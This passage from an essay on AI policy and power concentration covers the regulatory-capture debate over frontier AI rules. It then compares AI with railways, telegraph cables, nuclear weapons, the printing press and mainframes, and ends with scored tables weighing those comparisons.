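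The other leading developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, like Pachocki, want common limits on how capable AI may become. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and say AI regulation will be a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass.

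### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture," which happens when an industry's leading companies get regulation to work in their favor. He wrote that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the plan "does not work at all" for the "long tail of small custom models" that companies are also building.

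The cost argument is sound if the rules apply to small companies. Suppose complying costs $10 million a year. That's about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its current pace, but half the revenue of a startup with $20 million in sales.

So the dispute depends largely on who counts as a frontier developer. In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The draft classed models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. The European Union uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. At the chip prices used earlier for a run ten times as large, a run of that size costs about $14 million to $21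 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If computing gets cheaper at its historical rate, the cost will drop to $4 million to $6 million in five years.

Sacks is right, then, that a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations would cover more companies every year. Raising it to 10²⁶ would spare startups but could miss some of the best models, as Biden's order would have. Legislators could also set a threshold for company size. A 2025 California law applies its strictest requirements only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A similar revenue test would address much of Sacks's objection, but it would exclude a small company with a dangerous model.

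Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under liability, nobody needs permission to release a model, but a company pays if its product causes harm. Liability is easier on newcomers than approval and gives officials less power to favor particular companies. But a startup worth $50 million can't pay for a disaster that costs $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less than the potential harm warrants. This may not worry Sacks much, since he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

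In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the companies' warnings are sincere, because experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried and the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that protect their own companies.

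Some critics who want regulation also object to Anthropic's role in designing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing makes harm more likely, but asks why the company he sees as winning the race should set the pace. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the draft was a compromise he couldn't accept even with better terms. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill and that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

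The history of US airlines shows that regulation's effect on new companies depends on what the regulator has to decide. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the industry, approved no new major carrier in 40 years, according to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). The board asked whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Congress ended this system in 1978 but kept the safety checks on aircraft and crews, and many new airlines started up. Amodei's tests are closer to the safety checks, because a developer wouldn't have to show that the market needed another model. His fifth principle is riskier for newcomers, because if the government limits how fast the whole industry may advance, it may have to decide which companies get to advance.

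The waiting period could even help companies behind the leader. If it applied only to models well ahead of those already in use, the leader would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using its new model for research, while a company catching up could use its own immediately. This would depend on how Congress defined a "much more capable" model.

### What the reversed order changes

A government that pays for a technology can set conditions before anyone else owns it, as ARPA and NSF did when they required shared code and an open protocol. Anthropic and OpenAI have already built their models with private money, so a government that wants to impose such conditions on them has to pass a law or use its control of something the companies want, such as contracts or export licenses. By the time it does, the companies have customers, lobbyists and a better understanding of the technology than the officials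 they are dealing with.

Because the order is reversed, the state is also adding its power to a technology that a few companies already lead. NSF's handover in 1995 reduced the government's control over who could use the network, while the blacklisting of Anthropic and the secrecy over cryptography increase its influence over AI. Customers can't escape a government's demands by changing suppliers. Windows on Theory warns that centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future. The internet's naming system is some evidence that governments do slowly give up control.

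Still, the amount of government involvement is a poor predictor of concentration. The US government was deeply involved in both TCP/IP and the registration of .com names, but only .com registration became concentrated, because it came with a monopoly while TCP/IP came with open access.

The same is true of AI policy. Suppose two governments each require a safety test for new models. The first charges every developer $10 million and keeps the results secret, while the second charges 0.1% of revenue and publishes them. A startup with $20 million in sales would pay half its revenue to the first government and $20,000 to the second. Only the second test would give it a public result to show customers.

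## Choosing a comparison other than the internet

People who forecast how AI will affect power have compared it to railways, electricity, telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the printing press, as well as to the internet. Very different groups came to control these technologies, so the forecast depends heavily on which one is chosen for comparison.

This is known as the reference class problem. *The reference class problem and its implications for project management* (2010) illustrates it with a manager who wants to know whether a project will finish on time. She could look at past projects with the same scope, the same budget or the same technology. Each set would give her a different probability, and she can't be certain which set is right.

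AI poses the same problem. It needs expensive infrastructure, as railways did, but it is also software, and armies want it. Even the comparisons with other infrastructure conflict. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s as a warning that AI data centers could go underused, and cloud computing as evidence that infrastructure leaders can have sound finances.

### When the outside view works

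In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members privately estimated that they needed roughly two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team needed eight more years, and nobody ever used the book, as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

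He and his colleague Amos Tversky called the team's estimate an inside view because it was based on the details of the project, and the expert's answer an outside view because it was based on the record of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat their problems as unique, take the inside view and become too optimistic.

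Anyone who dismisses all precedents because AI is new risks the same mistake. But Kahneman adds that the outside view helps only if we choose the reference class well, and his expert knew of many teams that had tried almost exactly the same thing. Railway planners also have close precedents. Jason Collins reports in *The outside view* that they typically overestimate demand by 51%, and they can use that record to correct the next forecast.

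In a 2005 mailing-list debate, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant argued that taking an outside view means finding out what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing," which he distinguished from choosing analogies to support an argument. Nobody has a list of earlier AIs to use in this way.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both quoted in the essay *Model Combination and Adjustment*, disagree about what to do in such cases. Hanson thinks inventing new theories is far too easy, so he would rely on categories researchers have already found useful for related problems. Yudkowsky complains that everyone who takes the outside view seems to pick a different reference class and get a different answer. He would reason from causes and draw only rough conclusions. The essay recommends combining several reference classes and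 giving more weight to the relevant ones. It also says that an outside view works best when the past cases have a causal structure similar to the new one.

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May had seen officials go straight from a half-remembered precedent to a decision, and in *Thinking in Time* (1986) they proposed a check. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes how it works. Officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming, then write down how the precedent resembles the present case and how it differs. May thought that officials who couldn't name at least three likenesses and three differences should keep talking. The political scientist Alexander George likewise warned against drawing lessons from a single case.

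Neustadt and May's best example was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade because they weren't instructive. But a comparison with Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to launch a surprise air attack on Cuba.

Their lists are useful for the internet precedent too. We know that training a frontier model costs far more than launching Facebook did. It is unclear whether AI agents will tie businesses to one supplier. People who predict that AI will consolidate as search did are presuming that user data matters as much in AI.

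### Who profits from infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapur based their forecast of AI prices partly on six older industries: railways, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They found that companies that build infrastructure rarely keep much of the value it creates.

American railways returned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, counting both direct and indirect returns. Then the network caught up with demand, competition reduced margins, and many companies went bankrupt. In telecommunications, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the fiber boom of the late 1990s. Prices crashed, and investors lost about $2 trillion in market value. Airlines typically earn net margins of 2% to 4%, often less than their cost of capital. Narayanan and Kapur put electricity in the same group but give no figures for it.

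Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are the exceptions. Cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave, for example by charging them to move their data out. The chipmaker TSMC became nearly the only company that could make the most advanced chips.

Builders kept the value in only two of the six industries, and we know why those two did well. An AI company will probably keep more of the value if its customers can't easily leave or have nowhere else to go. We can check this separately for chips, models and applications, which makes it more useful than the one-in-three chance we might give AI's builders if we knew only that AI was "infrastructure," an estimate that would rest on just six cases.

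*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses similar history to predict that the market for AI models will come to resemble the electricity grid, with several suppliers, low prices and most of the value going to users. That wouldn't necessarily spread power, because a few users could get most of it. The paper's examples include Andrew Carnegie's steel business and Standard Oil, which both grew with the help of the railways. By about 1880 Standard Oil controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining, and it was large enough to demand secret discounts from the railways that carried its oil.

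### Did economics or regulation hold down returns?

Narayanan and Kapur report that their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar considers regulation the main reason railway, electricity and telecom companies couldn't keep more of the value. Kshirsagar gives a broader account in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, where he names three constraints on the American railways.

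1. The law eventually made them charge reasonable rates, based on weight and distance. They couldn't demand a share of a farmer's crop.
2. They couldn't see which farms were the most profitable.
3. They lacked the skills to run farms, and regulators stopped them from extending their dominance into other businesses.

Electricity and telecom companies faced similar limits. They sold kilowatt-hours or bandwidth, knew little about what their customers did with it, and mostly stayed out of their customers' businesses.

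The timing suggests that regulation can't be the whole explanation. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's account the constraints didn't take effect for nearly two decades. Many railways had already gone bankrupt in the panics of 1873 and 1893. The fiber companies failed mainly because they had built too much.

The United States deregulated airlines in 1978 and railways in 1980, so we can test the explanation against later events. Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* traces the railways' present profits to this deregulation, which supports Kshirsagar. But airlines still have thin margins. One likely reason for the difference is that many factories can use only one railway, while airlines can move their planes to any profitable route. AI models are more like airlines in this respect.

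Regulation could also raise profits. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how regulators guaranteed American electric utilities a rate of profit, which gave the utilities the confidence to build power plants ahead of demand.

If Kshirsagar is even partly right, the six industries are weaker evidence that AI companies will end up with modest profits. Some of the earlier companies earned little because the law limited what they could charge, and no law limits what AI companies charge. He thinks the other two constraints don't apply to AI suppliers either. A company that sells access to a model can see which of its customers' applications are succeeding, and it often sells its own applications.

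He also expects less benefit from a crash. Railway tracks laid in the 1880s were still useful in the 1920s, so society kept a working network after investors lost their money. Kshirsagar gives AI chips a useful life of one to three years, which would leave newcomers little worth buying. That estimate looks too pessimistic so far, since AI chips became more expensive to rent in early 2026. However, a shortage may have kept old chips in use longer than usual. He suggests open-weight models could serve the same purpose as the leftover track, because people could keep using them after their developers failed.

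His argument about prices is strongest where competition is weak. A model company can raise its prices if no law limits them, but its customers can then switch to a rival. He treats Anthropic as subordinate to Amazon, yet Anthropic also gets money and computing power from Google.

### Railways and political corruption

An industry can have great political power even when its investors do badly. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Ethan Zuckerman compares the AI boom with the building of the American railways, which took 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. He cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on AI data centers from 2025 to 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year.

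The railway era was also a low point for American democracy. Alliances of businessmen, called trusts, kept prices high and often bribed politicians to let them. A railway's owners could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put tracks and stations. Zuckerman expects AI companies to have a similar hidden influence over people's choices as AI becomes the main way to find information.

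Financial trouble didn't stop the railways' owners from becoming powerful. According to Kshirsagar, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railway mileage by the early 1900s, but railway owners struggled to pay their debts. Even if Narayanan and Kapur are right that selling access to models will be a poor business, the companies that do it could have a lot of political influence.

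But the railways depended on the government for land and loans, which gave them a strong reason to buy votes in Congress. That reason may apply less to AI companies. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal, which became public in 1872, a congressman had sold his colleagues cheap shares in the company building the Union Pacific, a line that relied on federal subsidies. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) describes the railways as keeping the rewards while the public took the risk. AI companies have raised most of their money privately, though they still need export licenses, military contracts and permission to build data centers. Federal support of the kind OpenAI's finance chief mentioned in 2025 would bring them closer to the railways' position.

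### Britain's telegraph cables

The submarine telegraph is a better comparison for the power a country can gain when its companies lead a technology. Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population* puts the cost of a cable at about £2 million. By the 1880s essentially four companies ran the business and had divided the world among themselves. In 1898 private companies owned almost 90% of the long-distance lines.

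The price of a 20-word telegram from Britain to New York fell from £20 in the summer of 1866 to £1 by 1888, when the rate was one shilling a word. Even so, only about 3% of the world's population could afford to send a telegram around the globe. AI has already reached far more people. ChatGPT alone has some 900 million users.

British companies owned about 80% of all submarine cables until the First World War, according to Ahvenainen, and the British government made use of this when the war began. On August 5, 1914, a British ship cut five German cables under the English Channel, following a 1912 plan described in a history published by the US Department of Defense. Germany couldn't easily do the same to Britain, because isolating Britain would have required cutting 49 cables, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

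Germany then had to send some of its messages over lines that Britain could monitor. In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed a military alliance with Mexico. His telegram to Washington went through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Learning of the plan contributed to the American government's decision to enter the war, according to EHNE, an encyclopedia of European history.

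Britain got this power without owning most of the cables, because it had authority over the companies that did. The US government has similar authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A country that depends on an American company's API could lose access in a day, as Germany lost its cables. But if the country ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the model would keep working. Britain's advantage shrank in the 1920s, when shortwave radio gave other countries a cheap way to avoid the cables.

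### Nuclear weapons and the printing press

Nuclear weapons spread slowly even though much of the science behind them was public. The United States had them to itself for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 with help from spies. In 1963 Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are expensive to make and hard to make in secret. Treaties and American promises to defend allies also slowed the spread.

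AI chips resemble uranium in some ways. Few companies can make the best ones, and large data centers are hard to hide. But anyone with a model's parameters can copy them as often as they like, which is impossible with uranium. AI companies also sell to the public, unlike makers of nuclear weapons. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting whether governments could limit the training of new models than for predicting whether they could control models people have already downloaded.

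The printing press is the standard example of a technology that spread power, but it also strengthened central authority. Demsas gives figures for both effects in The Argument. Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the 1300s and 12.5 million between 1454 and 1500, about ten times as many per year. The cost of producing a book fell by 67% in the first half-century of printing. Martin Luther could not have spread his attack on the Catholic Church so widely without the press.

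States benefited from cheap printed text too, because it helped them standardize their laws and keep central records. In England, a London standard displaced many regional varieties of English. Printing let more people publish, but it also gave governments more control over their populations. Counting the printers in each country would not have revealed the second effect. Printing resembles open-weight models more than frontier models, because a town could have its own press.

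### Mainframes, personal computers and the cloud

Computing has become more concentrated in some periods and less in others. In the 1960s only large organizations could afford a mainframe, and IBM dominated the market. In 1969, under antitrust pressure, IBM began selling software separately from its machines, which Brookings counts among the decisions that made room for other companies. Cheap processors made personal computers possible in the 1970s. Later, fast internet connections made it practical to keep data and programs in large data centers again, and three companies now lead that business.

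Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who wrote about the 1970s hobbyists in Windows on Theory, uses the mainframe comparison more to encourage people than to predict what will happen. He thinks concentrated power could be AI's "default path," but that people and legislators can still choose a different one. Personal computers also dispersed less power than their makers had hoped. Millions of people got their own machines, but by the late 1990s more than 90% of them ran Microsoft's operating system.

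Whether AI follows the same course depends partly on how much a small machine can do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. METR's recent trend shows the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling about every four months, so a home model a year behind would be limited to tasks about an eighth as long. The first personal computers were also far weaker than mainframes, but people wanted them for spreadsheets and letters, which didn't need a mainframe. Home models could likewise handle most household requests while the most valuable work stayed in data centers.

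### Scoring the comparisons

Comparing cases feature by feature can work better than using the first one that comes to mind. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict decisions in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time. Experts who listed analogies and rated their similarity were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for those who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer found that, for private-equity investments, a reference class gave better results than a few familiar analogies.

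The scores below run from 0 (low) to 2 (high). For fixed cost, 0 means a few individuals could afford to start, and 2 means it took a large company or a state. For speed, 0 means major improvements took decades, 1 means they took years, and 2 means they took months. For labor, 1 means the technology replaced a narrow range of work, and 2 means it replaced a wide range. The score for the state's role covers the early decades.

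| | Fixed cost | Network effects | Ease of copying | Speed | State role | Replaces labor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Unknown |
| Internet platforms | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A few companies |
| Railways | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | A few indebted owners, then regulation |
| Telegraph cables | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Four companies, one leading state |
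| Mainframes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | One company, then many small machines |
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Nine states |
| Printing press | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Many printers, stronger states |

We can measure how far a case is from AI by adding up the differences. Internet platforms differ from frontier AI by 2 on fixed cost, 2 on network effects, 1 on speed and 1 on labor, for a total of 6. If one feature seems more important than the others, we can multiply its difference before adding.

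| | Internet | Railways | Telegraph | Mainframes | Nuclear | Printing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features equal | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Speed counts double | 7 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Labor counts double | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Network effects count four times | 12 | 8 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| AI applications (fixed cost 0) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Weighting all the factors equally makes mainframes the closest match, which suggests early dominance by one company and then dispersal. Weighting network effects far above everything else makes nuclear weapons the closest match, which suggests control by a few states. For AI applications, which cost little to start, the internet is the closest match.

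The choice of cases matters as much as the weights. Without mainframes, which Narayanan and Kapur left out, railways tie with nuclear weapons. Doubling the weight on labor then puts railways ahead, while doubling the weight on speed instead puts nuclear weapons ahead.

These results are also less meaningful than they look. Mainframes score 1 on five of the six features, so they can't be far from any other technology. Nuclear weapons come first in one row largely because they have no network effects, but many unrelated things have none, so a feature that two technologies both lack tells us little about who will control either of them.

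It is safer to compare AI with other technologies one mechanism at a time. To judge whether a government could cut other countries off from AI, we can study telegraph cables, which a government once cut off from an enemy. Cloud computing is more useful for judging how suppliers keep their customers. No single case has to match AI in every respect, but we still have to check that the same cause is at work in both the case and AI. *Model Combination and Adjustment* warns that a forecast based on decades of rising processor speeds would have been badly wrong after 2004, when problems such as heat ended the trend.

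### Choosing a precedent for its conclusion

Scores can also hide the opinions of whoever assigned them. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to warnings about global warming, using 26 earlier alarms as analogies. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman checked the two he knew about. Green and Armstrong had scored the warning about radon, a radioactive gas found in some homes, as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Gelman's impression was that most experts think radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. A reader added that none of the 26 alarms had been scored as accurate.

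Precedents persuade people, so the temptation to choose one that suits an argument is strong. ASPI's *Another Munich crisis?* cites a study in which historical analogies shifted support for a foreign policy by about 7%, and notes that people who use them usually have a conclusion in mind already. Mumford argues that policymakers have increasingly picked analogies for their ideological usefulness since the start of the "War on Terror."

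Both sides of the argument over AI regulation cite the internet's history. Opponents of new rules point out that the internet flourished early on under light regulation. Brookings replies that the early internet was open partly because of earlier government action, such as the 1956 settlement that made AT&T open up its patents.

Neustadt and May suggested asking people attached to a precedent what new evidence would change their minds. Someone who expects AI to follow the same path as the mainframe, for example, should be ready to give up the comparison if the models that run on home computers start falling further behind.
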